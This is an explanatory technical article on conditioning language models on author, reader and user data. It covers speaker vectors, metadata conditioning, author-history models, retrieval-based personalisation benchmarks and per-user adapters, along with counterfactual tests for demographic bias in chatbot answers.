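# Conditioning language models on author and audience data: methods, gains and unequal outputs

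## Authors, audiences and user data as inputs to a text generator

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, based on the text it has received so far. That text may contain information about the writer whose work the model continues, the user who typed the request, or the people who will read the result. Conditioning means giving a model extra information of this kind, which changes the probabilities of what it writes. For example, in tests that OpenAI published in 2024, ChatGPT answered identical requests for projects in "ECE" differently depending on the user's first name. It treated the abbreviation as early childhood education for a user named Ashley and as electrical and computer engineering for a user named Anthony, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us*. Such clear cases were rare in the tests.

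### The probability of an answer, given a person

Take a request x, such as a question typed into a chatbot. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of these steps. Add information u about a person, and every step can shift:

p(y | x, u) = p(y₁ | x, u) × p(y₂ | x, u, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, u, y₁, y₂) × …

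The left side is the probability of answer y given request x and personal information u. *Large Human Language Models* (Soni, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) uses the same product for language modelling in general, with a "human context" in place of u. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of a personalised model on this product, saying that the model should return the most probable response given the query and the user's data. In the survey, u covers profile fields such as name and occupation, earlier dialogues with the model, texts the user has written, and records such as film ratings.

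In a chatbot, u often reaches the model as text alongside the request, so the analyst decides where to draw the line between x and u. A parent who types "my son is six, why is the sky blue?" has put both into one sentence. Developers can also supply u by retrieving passages from a stored history or by training an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the main weights stay fixed.

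### Author, reader and character

The person described by u may be the text's author, its reader or a character the model plays. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for a leaflet for patients in their eighties, pastes in two of her old leaflets, and tells the model to answer as a pharmacist. The nurse is the author whose style the model should imitate, the patients are the readers, and the pharmacist is a character who need not exist. An age of 82 should affect the text differently depending on whom it describes. If it describes the author, the text should resemble what 82-year-olds write. If it describes the reader, the leaflet might need larger print and a warning about other medicines. If it describes the character, the model should impersonate an 82-year-old. A model that confuses these roles could imitate an elderly writer when it should be adapting the leaflet for elderly readers.

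Author metadata is data about the person or source behind a text, such as age, place, an identity number, a website or earlier writings. Audience attributes describe the people who will read the output. A chatbot's reader is usually its user, but in the leaflet example the nurse types and the patients read. In *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024) make a related distinction between role-playing, where someone assigns a persona to the model, and personalisation, where the persona is the user's own. Researchers use "persona" for both, so it is easy to cite a finding about one as if it concerned the other.

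Some of the people who matter have none of these roles. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that helps physicians with clinical notes, where the output affects a patient who never uses the system. They also include the people whose web pages supplied the training text, many of whom didn't know it.

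### Where the information comes from

Data about a person can be a group attribute that millions share, such as "woman, aged 35 to 54", or an individual history, such as a year of one woman's emails. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) sorts methods by whether they adapt to a single user, to a persona that represents a group, or to all users at once. Soni and colleagues argue that groups alone are too coarse, because a person belongs to several groups to varying degrees and has habits that none of them explains.

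A model can also be told a user's attributes or infer them. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) supplied demographic information through four kinds of identity cue: a first name, a dialect, an earlier dialogue, and an explicit label such as "Black male". Implicit personalisation is a change in output caused by attributes that the model infers from indirect cues. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, illustrate it with the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American user and the answer "brown", whereas "colour" suggests the black and white ball used in British football.

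Current assistants collect both sorts of data. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of late 2026, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (guidance the user writes in the settings), stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. Memory here means keeping facts or conversations from earlier sessions and feeding them into later ones. ChatGPT looks for personal context when it is likely to improve a response. If chat history is on, it may also use the account name, the cue that separated Ashley from Anthony.

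Claude, Anthropic's assistant, saves memories by topic during a conversation, and the feature is on by default for individual plans. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude does not store topics such as health, race, religion or gender identity unless users opt in. This restricts the use of stated attributes more than inferred ones, because a user's name or dialect can still suggest an ethnicity that no memory entry records.

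### What a label changes: a worked example

A model trained without author data has to produce one set of probabilities for everybody. Soni and colleagues describe it as treating documents by many different people as the work of "a single universal author". In symbols, if k stands for a kind of author, the best such a model can do is an average:

p(y | x) = Σₖ p(k | x) × p(y | x, k)

The first factor, p(k | x), is the weight of each kind of author, and the second is what that kind would write. Adding a label u changes the weight to p(k | x, u). The sum describes what an ideal predictor would output, and training pushes the network towards that output, but the network need not contain a table of author kinds.

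The football example can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose Americans wrote 70% of the training texts that mention the ball's colour and Britons wrote 30%. Americans write "brown" 90% of the time and Britons 5%, and all the remaining texts have "black and white". Without author data, the model should give "brown" a probability of 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645, which fits neither group. If a label such as a British web address raises the British weight from 30% to 95%, the probability of "brown" falls to 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.09. For a British text that does contain "black and white", the probability of the correct continuation rises from 0.355 to about 0.91, and its surprise (the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability) drops from 1.49 bits to 0.14. The label helps this much because the two groups differ sharply and members of each mostly agree.

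The same average appears when developers train a chatbot on human judgements of its answers. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the usual training target as the average, over all users, of what each would prefer. If half the users want technical detail and half want a plain analogy, the target is a blend of the two.

Labels do much worse when members of a group differ among themselves. Suppose half of all people who ask for help with a new phone want basic steps and half want advanced settings, while among people over 60 the split is 60 to 40 in favour of basic steps. The age label reduces uncertainty about what an older user wants by only about 0.03 bits per answer. A model that samples in proportion to the group will give older users the wrong kind of help 48% of the time, compared with 50% without the label. If the model instead always returns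 the most probable answer, as in Liu and colleagues' definition, it will be right for 60% of older users, up from 52% with sampling, but the 40% who want advanced settings will always get basic steps.

The errors there were stereotyping and homogenisation. Stereotyping is applying a belief about a group to an individual without evidence about that individual. Homogenisation is replacing the variety within a group with one typical answer, as when the 60–40 mix became basic steps for everyone.

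A user's own history can correct a wrong guess based on their group, provided the group weights were not too extreme to begin with. Suppose an older user asked last week about writing scripts, which half of the people who want advanced settings would do but only 5% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this user wants advanced settings rises from 40% to 87%. If the model's training data exaggerated the age difference, so that the model starts from 10%, the same evidence raises the probability only to 53%. An exaggerated belief about a group therefore distorts the model's estimate even after the user has supplied evidence against it.

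### Testing whether identity changes the answer

Researchers use a counterfactual test to find out whether a user's identity affects a model's output. They send the same request repeatedly, changing only the identity, and compare the distributions of answers. Jin and colleagues define the effect causally. A user's background has an effect if, for at least one pair of backgrounds u₀ and u₁, the distribution of responses changes when the experimenter switches the background from u₀ to u₁ and holds the meaning of the request fixed.

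Testing whether a name changes a chatbot's answers requires comparing distributions, because a chatbot usually draws its answers at random. If a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time under either of two names, a pair of answers, one under each name, will disagree in 50% of trials although the names have no effect. If one name raises the share of "yes" to 60%, the chance that a pair disagrees is still exactly 50%, so one pair cannot distinguish the two situations. With 100 samples per name, the ten-point gap is about 1.4 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce. With 400, it is nearly three times the standard error. Rare effects need far more samples. For example, the difference between one and two stereotyped answers per thousand reaches two standard errors only with roughly 12,000 samples per name.

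Researchers often spread the samples over many requests. For *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) drew only three responses per prompt but collected about 10.5 million across 1,666 questions, seven models and many versions of each cue. For its study of user names, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI analyzed millions of real requests to detect stereotyped differences that occur only a small percentage of the time. Such designs can establish an average difference with confidence, but they show much less about any one question, because three answers per prompt are very few.

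It is also hard to change only the identity in a request. A researcher can swap one name for another without changing anything else, but has to rewrite the request to put it into another dialect. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 convert essay prompts into African-American English, and in their printed example the instruction to use specific reasons became just "why". If the resulting essays differ in quality, the missing instruction may be part of the cause.

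### Useful and harmful differences

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares answers by their conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. If two versions of a request differ only in an attribute that is irrelevant to the task, the distribution of these features should be roughly the same for both. Requiring identical wording would be too strict. In OpenAI's own illustration, ChatGPT greets Jack with "Hey Jack! How's it going?" and Jill with "Hi Jill! How is your day going?", a difference few people would call harmful.

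An eight-year-old and a chemistry student who ask why iron rusts should get explanations that differ in vocabulary and depth but agree on the chemistry. When Weeber and colleagues put a health question to Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the user's name changed the answer itself. The model answered "yes" when it had no information about the user. With a name in the prompt, it still answered "yes" for men's names but "no" for women's and unisex names. Doctors had verified that the correct answer did not depend on the user's demographics, so at least one group received wrong advice.

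A ban on all differences between answers would fail because, in medicine for example, sex or ancestry sometimes alters a risk. Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male). A language model sorted them under a policy written with domain experts. It marked 1,737 pairs as invariant, meaning both versions should receive the same answer, as with cooking instructions for a black or a white user. Another 379 were dependent, such as a request for notable female or male filmmakers. Of the 1,144 pairs drawn from health conversations, only 87 were dependent.

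The other 466 pairs were "agnostic", meaning that either a tailored or a neutral answer would do, as with advice before a blind date. Sorting prompts this way depends on values as much as on facts. Guan and colleagues would personalise the answer to "What happens after death?", giving one user a biological account and another Christian teaching. Some readers will think this respects the user's beliefs, while others will think the chatbot is just repeating people's convictions back to them. Jin and colleagues would ask whether the adapted answer does more good than the plain one, whether using the attribute breaks a law, and whether users know about the practice and accept it. Demir and colleagues concede that their labels are also contestable, and they plan to release the prompt pairs without the scoring rubrics so that nobody treats their judgements as ground truth.

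## Training a model on labelled authors and sources

In the football example, a British web address changes the prediction only if the model has learned how pages at British addresses differ from other pages. Developers can teach the model these differences by attaching a label to each training text, such as the author's identity number or the site that published it. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts each word from the label and the preceding words.

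### Speaker vectors

In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) wanted to stop chatbots from contradicting themselves. A model they trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation gave its home as Los Angeles, Madrid or England, depending on the wording of the question. The model produced the most likely reply across all its training data, regardless of who had written it.

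To fix this, they gave each speaker i a vector vᵢ, a list of numbers that the network receives every time it produces a word. Training adjusts these numbers together with the rest of the network, so the vector comes to encode whatever helps predict that person's replies. Nobody has to record the speaker's age or country. People who write alike end up with similar vectors, so the model can infer facts about one user from another. If one British-sounding user has said that he lives in the UK, the model becomes more likely to give that answer for a similar user who was never asked. Because this guess is based on similarity, it will be wrong for a British-sounding user who lives in Spain.

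Adding vectors for 74,003 Twitter users lowered the model's perplexity from 47.2 to 42.2. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprise per token in bits, so a value of 47 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens. Human judges compared pairs of answers to related questions and, leaving out ties, found the model with user vectors more consistent than the one without them in 56.7% of cases. Its answers still contradicted each other at times. One simulated user, who lived in Jakarta but came from England, gave business as their field of study in one answer and psychology in the next.

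Li and colleagues also built a version that depends on the person addressed. It combines the vectors of speaker i and addressee j:

Vᵢⱼ = tanh(W₁vᵢ + W₂vⱼ)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights learned in training, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. After training on scripts of *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, the model would reply "Of course, I love you, Emily" when Emily had asked. However, adding the addressee's vector hardly improved prediction. Perplexity fell from 27.3 to 25.4 with the speaker's vector, and to 25.0 with both. The researchers suspected that scripts for 13 characters were too little data.

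A speaker vector also requires a lot of text from that speaker. The Twitter users had each taken part in at least 60 exchanges. A new speaker would have no vector. Some later methods similarly learn a short prefix for each user.

### Control codes and article fields

A label can also be an ordinary token at the start of the text. For *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text in which every passage began with a control code for its origin, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. The model learns p(x | c), the probability of text x given code c, which is the product from the previous section with c in place of u. Given the opening "A knife", the model produced a scene of terror under the code for horror stories and a four-star review of a knife that "does the job well" under the code for reviews.

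For general web pages, the code was the page's address. A user could invent an address that contained a topic or a date, and the model would write a page to match. An analyst can also estimate which code, and so which part of the training data, a given text best matches by comparing how probable the text is under each code.

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to journalism with a model called Grover. They collected 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 sites and split each article into site, date, authors, headline and body. During training they dropped each field at random 10% of the time, and everything except the body 35% of the time, so that Grover could work with whatever fields a user supplied. It could generate an article from a headline, or a plausible author for an existing article.

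Supplying the metadata lowered perplexity on the article's body by 0.6 to 0.9 points. The largest version reached a perplexity of 8.7, so the metadata reduced its loss by roughly 0.1 bits per token. But the test supplied or withheld all the fields together, and a headline contains a good deal of information about the body, so the result doesn't show how much the author's name contributed.

When Grover rewrote articles from known propaganda sites, raters' average score for trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. Raters judged whether the article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the score mostly reflects style. For ordinary news, human journalists wrote better articles than this 2019 model.

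### Labels that disappear before training ends

CTRL always needs a code, which is awkward for a general-purpose model whose users may not supply one. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, solved this with metadata conditioning then cooldown, or MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document follows a line with its site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model is scored on how well it predicts the document, but not the address. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the documents come without addresses.

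The cooldown is essential. A model that saw addresses throughout training averaged only 50.3 on ten standard tests when it was tested without them, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. With the cooldown, the average rose to 56.7. An ordinary model of the same size (1.6 billion parameters) needed 240 billion tokens of text to reach that score, while MeCo needed 160 billion, which is where the headline figure of 33% less data comes from.

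The gain in points is small and uneven across tests. Scores rose by 5.2 points on a set of elementary science questions and fell by 1.6 on a set about social situations. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per experiment, but MeCo scored higher at all four model sizes they tried, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

Replacing each address with a random string left the average score at 56.7. The addresses evidently helped by showing which pages belonged together, not by identifying the source as, say, Wikipedia. Using only the ending of the address, such as "org", lowered the score to 56.2. The experiment covered only websites, but if the same holds for people, an anonymous identity number would group a writer's texts as effectively as a name, so removing names from training data would not remove the author signal.

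The meaning of an address does matter at inference, when a trained model is in use. On a test of common-sense questions, the MeCo model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model less likely to produce toxic text. Invented addresses also helped, and using one made up for each test raised the model's average across ten tests to 57.2. The same addresses barely affected an ordinary model.

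Other teams have since found that the benefit depends on the kind of label. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), web addresses sped up training, but quality scores and broad labels for topic or format made no noticeable difference. A model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion. Gao and colleagues had obtained good results with topic labels, but theirs were specific phrases such as "technology leader biography". *Beyond URLs* (2025) also suggests that specificity matters, since fine-grained labels sped up training and coarse ones did not. Combining two useful kinds of label brought no further gain. A label such as "woman, aged 35 to 54" would be coarse by this standard, though none of these experiments included one.

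Developers now use the technique in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that each training text for that open model began with a readable line giving its content type, language, domain and source. At first the model was trained to predict both this line and the text, and later only the text. These labels describe the document and give only indirect information about the writer, through the site or the type of text.

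### When labels help and when they hurt

MeCo raised test scores, but its perplexity on held-out text was no better than that of ordinary training (13.3 against 13.2). In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) investigated this mismatch using artificial languages, for which they knew exactly what each label meant.

The researchers built sentences from rules at five levels, with two sets of rules to choose from at each level, which gives 2⁵ = 32 grammars. A complete label has five tokens, one for the set chosen at each level. They trained small models with none, one, three or all five of these tokens. Half of the training sentences carried the label and half had blanks in its place. They then gave each model the beginning of a sentence without a label and counted how often it finished the sentence grammatically.

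| Label tokens in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Models trained with detailed labels performed very badly when the prompt was very short. With longer prompts, the models trained with one or three label tokens did somewhat better than the model trained with none. Training with the complete label gave no clear advantage at any prompt length.

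The weighted average from the previous section explains the pattern, with grammars in place of kinds of author. Labels make it easier to learn how to continue a sentence once the grammar is known, but they give the model less practice at recognising the grammar from the text. Higuchi and colleagues checked this by training simple classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' internal activity. For models trained with three or five label tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance after a five-token prompt. After 50 or 100 tokens, these models had largely caught up.

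Training with labels therefore helps when the user later supplies a label or the prompt is long enough for the model to infer it, but hurts when the prompt is short and unlabelled. This fits MeCo's gains, because its main tests put five worked examples before each question, which made the prompts long. The damage may be smaller in practice than in the table, since these small models had no cooldown and learned an invented language. If the pattern carries over to people, the riskiest case would be a short first message from a user the model has no information about.

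### An author's earlier texts as the condition

Instead of a label, a model can learn from the author's earlier writing. Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, define the task as estimating

Pr(wₜ,ᵢ | wₜ,₁:ᵢ₋₁, U₁:ₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ,ᵢ is the i-th token of a person's t-th text, the next term stands for the earlier tokens in that text, and U₁:ₜ₋₁ is a "user state" derived from all the person's earlier texts. Unlike a speaker vector, the state can be computed for someone absent from the training data. It can also change over time, as a person's mood does.

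Their model, HaRT, extends GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It puts a person's posts in order of time and cuts them into blocks of 1,024 tokens. After each block it updates the user state:

Uᵢ = tanh(W_U Uᵢ₋₁ + W_H H⁽ᴱ⁾)

Uᵢ₋₁ is the state before block i, H⁽ᴱ⁾ is the output of the network's eleventh layer for that block, and W_U and W_H are learned weights that determine how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new block to add. When HaRT processes the next block, its second layer uses the state to set how much attention each earlier token gets. The model therefore receives the person's history as a compressed vector, which affects how it processes every later post.

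Soni and colleagues trained HaRT on posts by about 100,000 Facebook and Twitter users. On posts by users outside its training data, its perplexity was 26.1, compared with 48.5 for a GPT-2 trained on the same data, a difference of about 0.9 bits per token. Part of this gain probably comes from longer context rather than from modelling a person. HaRT could draw on thousands of tokens of a user's earlier text, in which the same names and topics are likely to recur, while GPT-2 was trained on single messages.

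They then fine-tuned both models, training them further on labelled examples of a particular task. HaRT scored 71.1 and GPT-2 68.6 at judging a tweet's stance on subjects such as abortion, measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For sentiment, the scores were 78.3 and 76.8. HaRT still reached 70.8 on stance and 77.7 on sentiment when it received no history, so most of the improvement came from the way it was trained. Reading the author's history added only about half a point.

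### Group attributes, individual history or both

People also belong to groups, and a model might do better if it had information about both the individual and their groups. *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models* (Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of HaRT that each learned a second task besides predicting the next token. One predicted the author's age, and the other predicted a personality score for openness to new ideas.

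This improved predictions about the person. The correlation between estimated and actual age rose from 0.868 for HaRT to 0.890 for the version trained on age, and the correlation for openness rose from 0.619 to 0.658. On tasks about a single document, the same version did worse than HaRT. Scores fell from 71.1 to 70.8 for stance, from 65.7 to 64.5 for the topic of reviews by people over 45, and from 64.3 to 62.6 for telling whether a reviewer was under 35 or over 45. Perplexity also worsened, from 28.2 to 31.8.

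The drop on the last task looks odd because the model had been trained to predict age. It may have done worse because it had learned to predict age from long histories, and the reviews came without any. HaRT, with individual context only, had the best score on every document-level task, but its lead over a GPT-2 without any author context was not statistically significant. The results also don't show what happens when a prompt states the author's age, because here the model had to predict it.

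### Author history in a larger model

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a larger model might already have learned enough about how people differ. In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They gathered 889 million tokens of text by 117,656 authors from blogs, books, Reddit, Twitter, Amazon reviews and the question site StackExchange. They then joined each author's texts, in chronological order where dates were available, and continued training Llama on them with an adapter. They call the resulting model HU-Llama.

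As a control, the researchers trained another copy of Llama on the same texts in the ordinary way, treating each document separately. To compare the models, they trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representation of a text. The table gives F1 scores for the six tasks that concern a single document. In the first four, the classifier predicts the star rating that accompanied a review.

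| Model | Films | Businesses | Books | Electronics | Stance | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no history | 58.0 | 66.0 | 59.9 | 59.1 | 64.3 | 62.0 |
| Llama, with history | 55.1 | 63.4 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 63.0 | 61.4 |
| Control, no history | 58.3 | 65.6 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 69.3 | 63.2 |
| HU-Llama, with history | 58.5 | 66.8 | 61.9 | 60.9 | 67.1 | 62.9 |

Adding the author's earlier texts lowered ordinary Llama's scores on all four review tasks and on stance and sentiment, but improved its estimates of age and occupation. HU-Llama, which was trained on text ordered by author, beat ordinary Llama on every task. However, the control achieved part of that gain without any author history. It came within about a point of HU-Llama on the review tasks and beat it on stance and sentiment, where few authors in the datasets had any earlier tweets on file.

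Another experiment weakens the case for author-ordered training. When Soni and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary Llama for each task with the history included, it scored 1.1 to 3.9 points higher on the four review tasks than when fine-tuned without history. HU-Llama, fine-tuned the same way, beat it on only one of the four. An ordinary model can apparently learn to use an author's history if it trains on the task itself. The adapter changed only about 0.17% of the model's parameters, though, so fuller training might achieve more.

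Including a reviewer's past reviews also caused errors. One reviewer, whose earlier reviews included long complaints, wrote a delighted account of a first Chinese meal and gave it four stars. The fine-tuned model given only this review predicted four stars, while the one also given the earlier complaints predicted one.

Almost all of these results concern classification, so they are only indirect evidence about generated text. A model that rates reviews more accurately because it has information about the reviewer might not write a better review in that person's voice. HaRT's lower perplexity is more direct evidence, since models generate text by predicting the next token, but perplexity doesn't measure the quality of a finished passage.

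### Generating text in a measured style

*Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (2025) tested a model trained on author labels by prompting it with only a tag for a novelist, such as Dickens or Twain. A separate classifier assigned 81% of 25,000 generated sentences to the intended author. This figure overstates how well the model had captured style, because the classifier relied partly on characters' names. It identified Twain by "Tom" and "Huck" as well as by his dialect spellings.

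In *Personalized Text Generation with Fine-Grained Linguistic Control*, Alhafni, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by describing style with features a program can count. They took 106,148 blog posts and reviews by 251 authors and measured text length, number of sentences, reading difficulty, and the frequency of parts of speech, grammatical relations and links between ideas. They averaged each measure over an author's texts and sorted the averages into up to ten ranges. During training, they put the resulting list, with entries such as "8 to 11 verbs", in front of the author's texts as extra tokens. At test time, they gave the model the list and the first sentence of a text to continue.

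A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way gave the best results. Its output fell within the requested ranges more often than that of the same model trained on the same texts without the lists. GPT-3.5, a much larger model that received the list only in its prompt, produced output in the requested range 22% of the time on average.

Because each attribute has its own token, a user can change one without changing the others. To test this, the researchers generated 14,206 texts, each with a single attribute altered, and counted a success whenever the text moved in the requested direction. This standard is lenient, since in one example the requested length rose from five or six sentences to at least 21 and the model wrote seven. The success rate varied with the attribute and the size of the change, and for some attributes it peaked at certain values and fell on either side.

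The method needs a lot of writing from each author. Performance fell when Alhafni and colleagues limited the training text to 20,000 words per author, and fell further as they lowered the limit to 1,000.

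## Supplying a user's history or profile when the model writes

Alhafni and colleagues' model had to train on thousands of words by each author, so it could not imitate a new user. Developers can instead train one model for everybody and supply data about the individual with each request. For example, a journalist with 270 published articles might want a headline for a new one about why cats ignore their owners. The system could copy some of her old articles into the prompt, condense them into a written profile, or store what it has learned about her as numbers. It could also write several headlines and use a model of her preferences to choose one.

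### The LaMP benchmark

Researchers usually compare these methods on LaMP (Language Model Personalization), a benchmark that Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023) built from real people's text and choices. Each test item consists of an input, the output that a particular person produced, and that person's earlier inputs and outputs.

In three of LaMP's seven tasks, the model picks a label: which of two papers a researcher cited, which of 15 tags a user gave a film, or how many stars a user gave in a product review. In the other four, it writes a news headline, the title of a research paper, the subject line of an email or a tweet. For these, the score depends on how many words the model's text shares with what the person wrote. Later papers often add an older LaMP task, sorting news articles into categories, and leave out the email task, which uses a private collection.

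The headline task measures how well a model imitates a journalist. A high score is no evidence that the model can adapt text to an audience, because the task doesn't test whether the journalist's readers would like the result.

### Past texts in the prompt

With retrieval, the system stores the journalist's articles and headlines as text. When she submits a new article, it searches her archive for similar ones and copies the closest few, with their headlines, into the prompt. The search can rank articles by shared words, giving rare words more weight, as the standard method BM25 does, or it can compare vectors that represent the articles' meaning. The system needs no training specific to her, and it can use an article she published this morning at once.

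Salemi and colleagues tried this with a small, 250-million-parameter model fine-tuned on each task. For users it had not seen in training, accuracy at identifying citations rose from 0.518 to 0.734, and accuracy at tagging films rose from 0.468 to 0.556. Larger models without fine-tuning gained less, and their scores on tweets fell slightly.

Supplying a user's history or profile lengthens the prompt for every request, which slows the model. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, timed several methods on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. An average request took 32 milliseconds with no history, 45 with retrieved records and 462 with the user's full history.

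Retrieval fails when the user's history contains nothing relevant, such as when a political reporter writes about cats for the first time. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, simulated this by leaving each user with only the 100 records least similar to the request. Adding one retrieved record lowered citation accuracy from 0.659 with no history to 0.626.

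### Which part of a record helps

A retrieved record contains both an old article and its headline, and either could be responsible for the improvement. In *Understanding the Role of User Profile*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects by pairing inputs (here, articles) from one set of records with outputs (headlines) from another. For example, a prompt might pair strangers' articles with the journalist's own headlines.

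Most of the improvement came from the user's own outputs. Results changed little when the inputs came from other users or were paired with the wrong outputs. When the researchers removed the inputs altogether, results were about as good for headlines and better for film tags and paper titles. Product ratings were the exception, because a "4" is uninformative without its review. Removing the inputs also made room for more records in the prompt, which raised the F1 score for film tags from 0.571 to 0.626. That gain would probably be smaller now, because current models accept much longer prompts than the small model in this study.

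Similar records by other people improved film tags and paper titles but made the other four tasks worse. For example, another journalist's headline on the same subject is a poor substitute for one of the user's own. Records near the start of the prompt also had more influence than later ones.

### How many records are enough

*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of retrieved records on six LaMP tasks, using the newer Qwen3.5-9B. The table's quality index combines the scores from all six tasks. The last column gives the share of requests whose output was worse than with no history.

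| Records | Quality index | Extra tokens in the prompt | Requests made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.15 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 97.56 | 200 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 98.45 | 560 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 98.71 | 918 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 97.93 | 1,755 | 31.7% |

Adding one record from the user's history to the prompt produces more than half of the largest average gain. Going from five records to ten nearly doubles the length of the history in the prompt, lowers average quality and makes the output worse for more requests.

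No fixed number suits every request, so the researchers trained a small controller to choose. It receives 20 candidate records and repeatedly either adds one to the prompt or stops, and it may stop before adding any. To produce training examples, they tried out many sequences of records S and scored each one:

J(S) = gain + β × specificity − λ × cost

The gain is how much the profile raises the probability of the user's real output compared with an empty profile. Specificity is how much more the user's own record helps than similar records from other people. Cost is the number of added tokens, and β and λ weight the last two terms.

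The resulting method, ENOUGH, used 510 tokens of history on average and scored higher than the best competing method, which used 905. It usually stopped at a sensible point. When the researchers forced it to add three more records after it had chosen to stop, the additions were worthwhile in 10% of cases and harmed the output in 36%.

They also tested how much of the benefit depended on the records being the user's own. The user's own records raised the log-probability of the correct output by 0.041 per token, matched records from other users raised it by 0.024, and another person's whole profile raised it by only 0.005. Some of the apparent benefit of personalisation therefore comes from having a relevant example to copy, whoever wrote it.

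### A written summary

A system can also condense the journalist's archive into a profile such as "writes about pets and family life; prefers short, joking headlines that address the reader". A language model can write the profile in advance, and the system then adds the same few dozen words to each prompt. *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023) combined such summaries with retrieved records. The work was intended for voice assistants, where response time matters, and one vector-based search method added 10 to 30 seconds per request.

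The profile takes little storage, but the system has to update it as the author publishes more, and it leaves out most of the detail in the author's 270 headlines. If the profile wrongly generalises from a few jokes, the mistake enters every later prompt, including a prompt for an obituary headline, whereas a badly chosen record from the author's history affects only one request.

### One adapter per user

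The history can also go into the model's weights. Tan and colleagues gave each user a separate adapter, an approach they call One PEFT Per User, or OPPU (PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning). For an input x, a layer with the fixed weight matrix W₀ normally computes W₀x. With an adapter, it computes

h = W₀x + BAx

where A and B are two thin matrices that training adjusts. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, A and B contain 65,536 numbers between them, compared with 16.8 million in W₀.

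For the journalist, the system trains A and B throughout the model on her articles and headlines. At request time, it loads her adapter, so the prompt needs to contain only the new article. This took 36 milliseconds in the timing test on Qwen2.5-7B, slightly more than using no history. Training took about 20 seconds per user. An adapter of this kind has about 4.2 million parameters, or 8.4 megabytes at two bytes each, so adapters for a million users would take up 8.4 terabytes.

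OPPU works better than retrieval when the user's archive is off-topic. In the test with the 100 least similar records, its citation accuracy stayed at 0.683. On film tags, an adapter raised the accuracy of Llama 2, an older open model, from 0.478 to 0.600. Adding a written profile and one retrieved record raised it to 0.648. These figures come from the 100 users with the longest histories, who provide the most data for training an adapter.

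An adapter is harder to change than an archive. If the journalist moves from pets to finance, the weights still reflect her old writing until the system retrains the adapter. Removing the influence of a single article also requires retraining.

### Adapters without training for each user

*Personalized Pieces* (2024) describes a less resource-intensive method called PER-PCS. Developers train full adapters for a few representative users, known as sharers, and split each adapter into pieces, one per layer. For each layer, the system selects the pieces that best fit a new user's history. The journalist might get an early layer from one sharer and a later one from another. Assembling her adapter requires no training, but the adapter can only combine habits the sharers already had.

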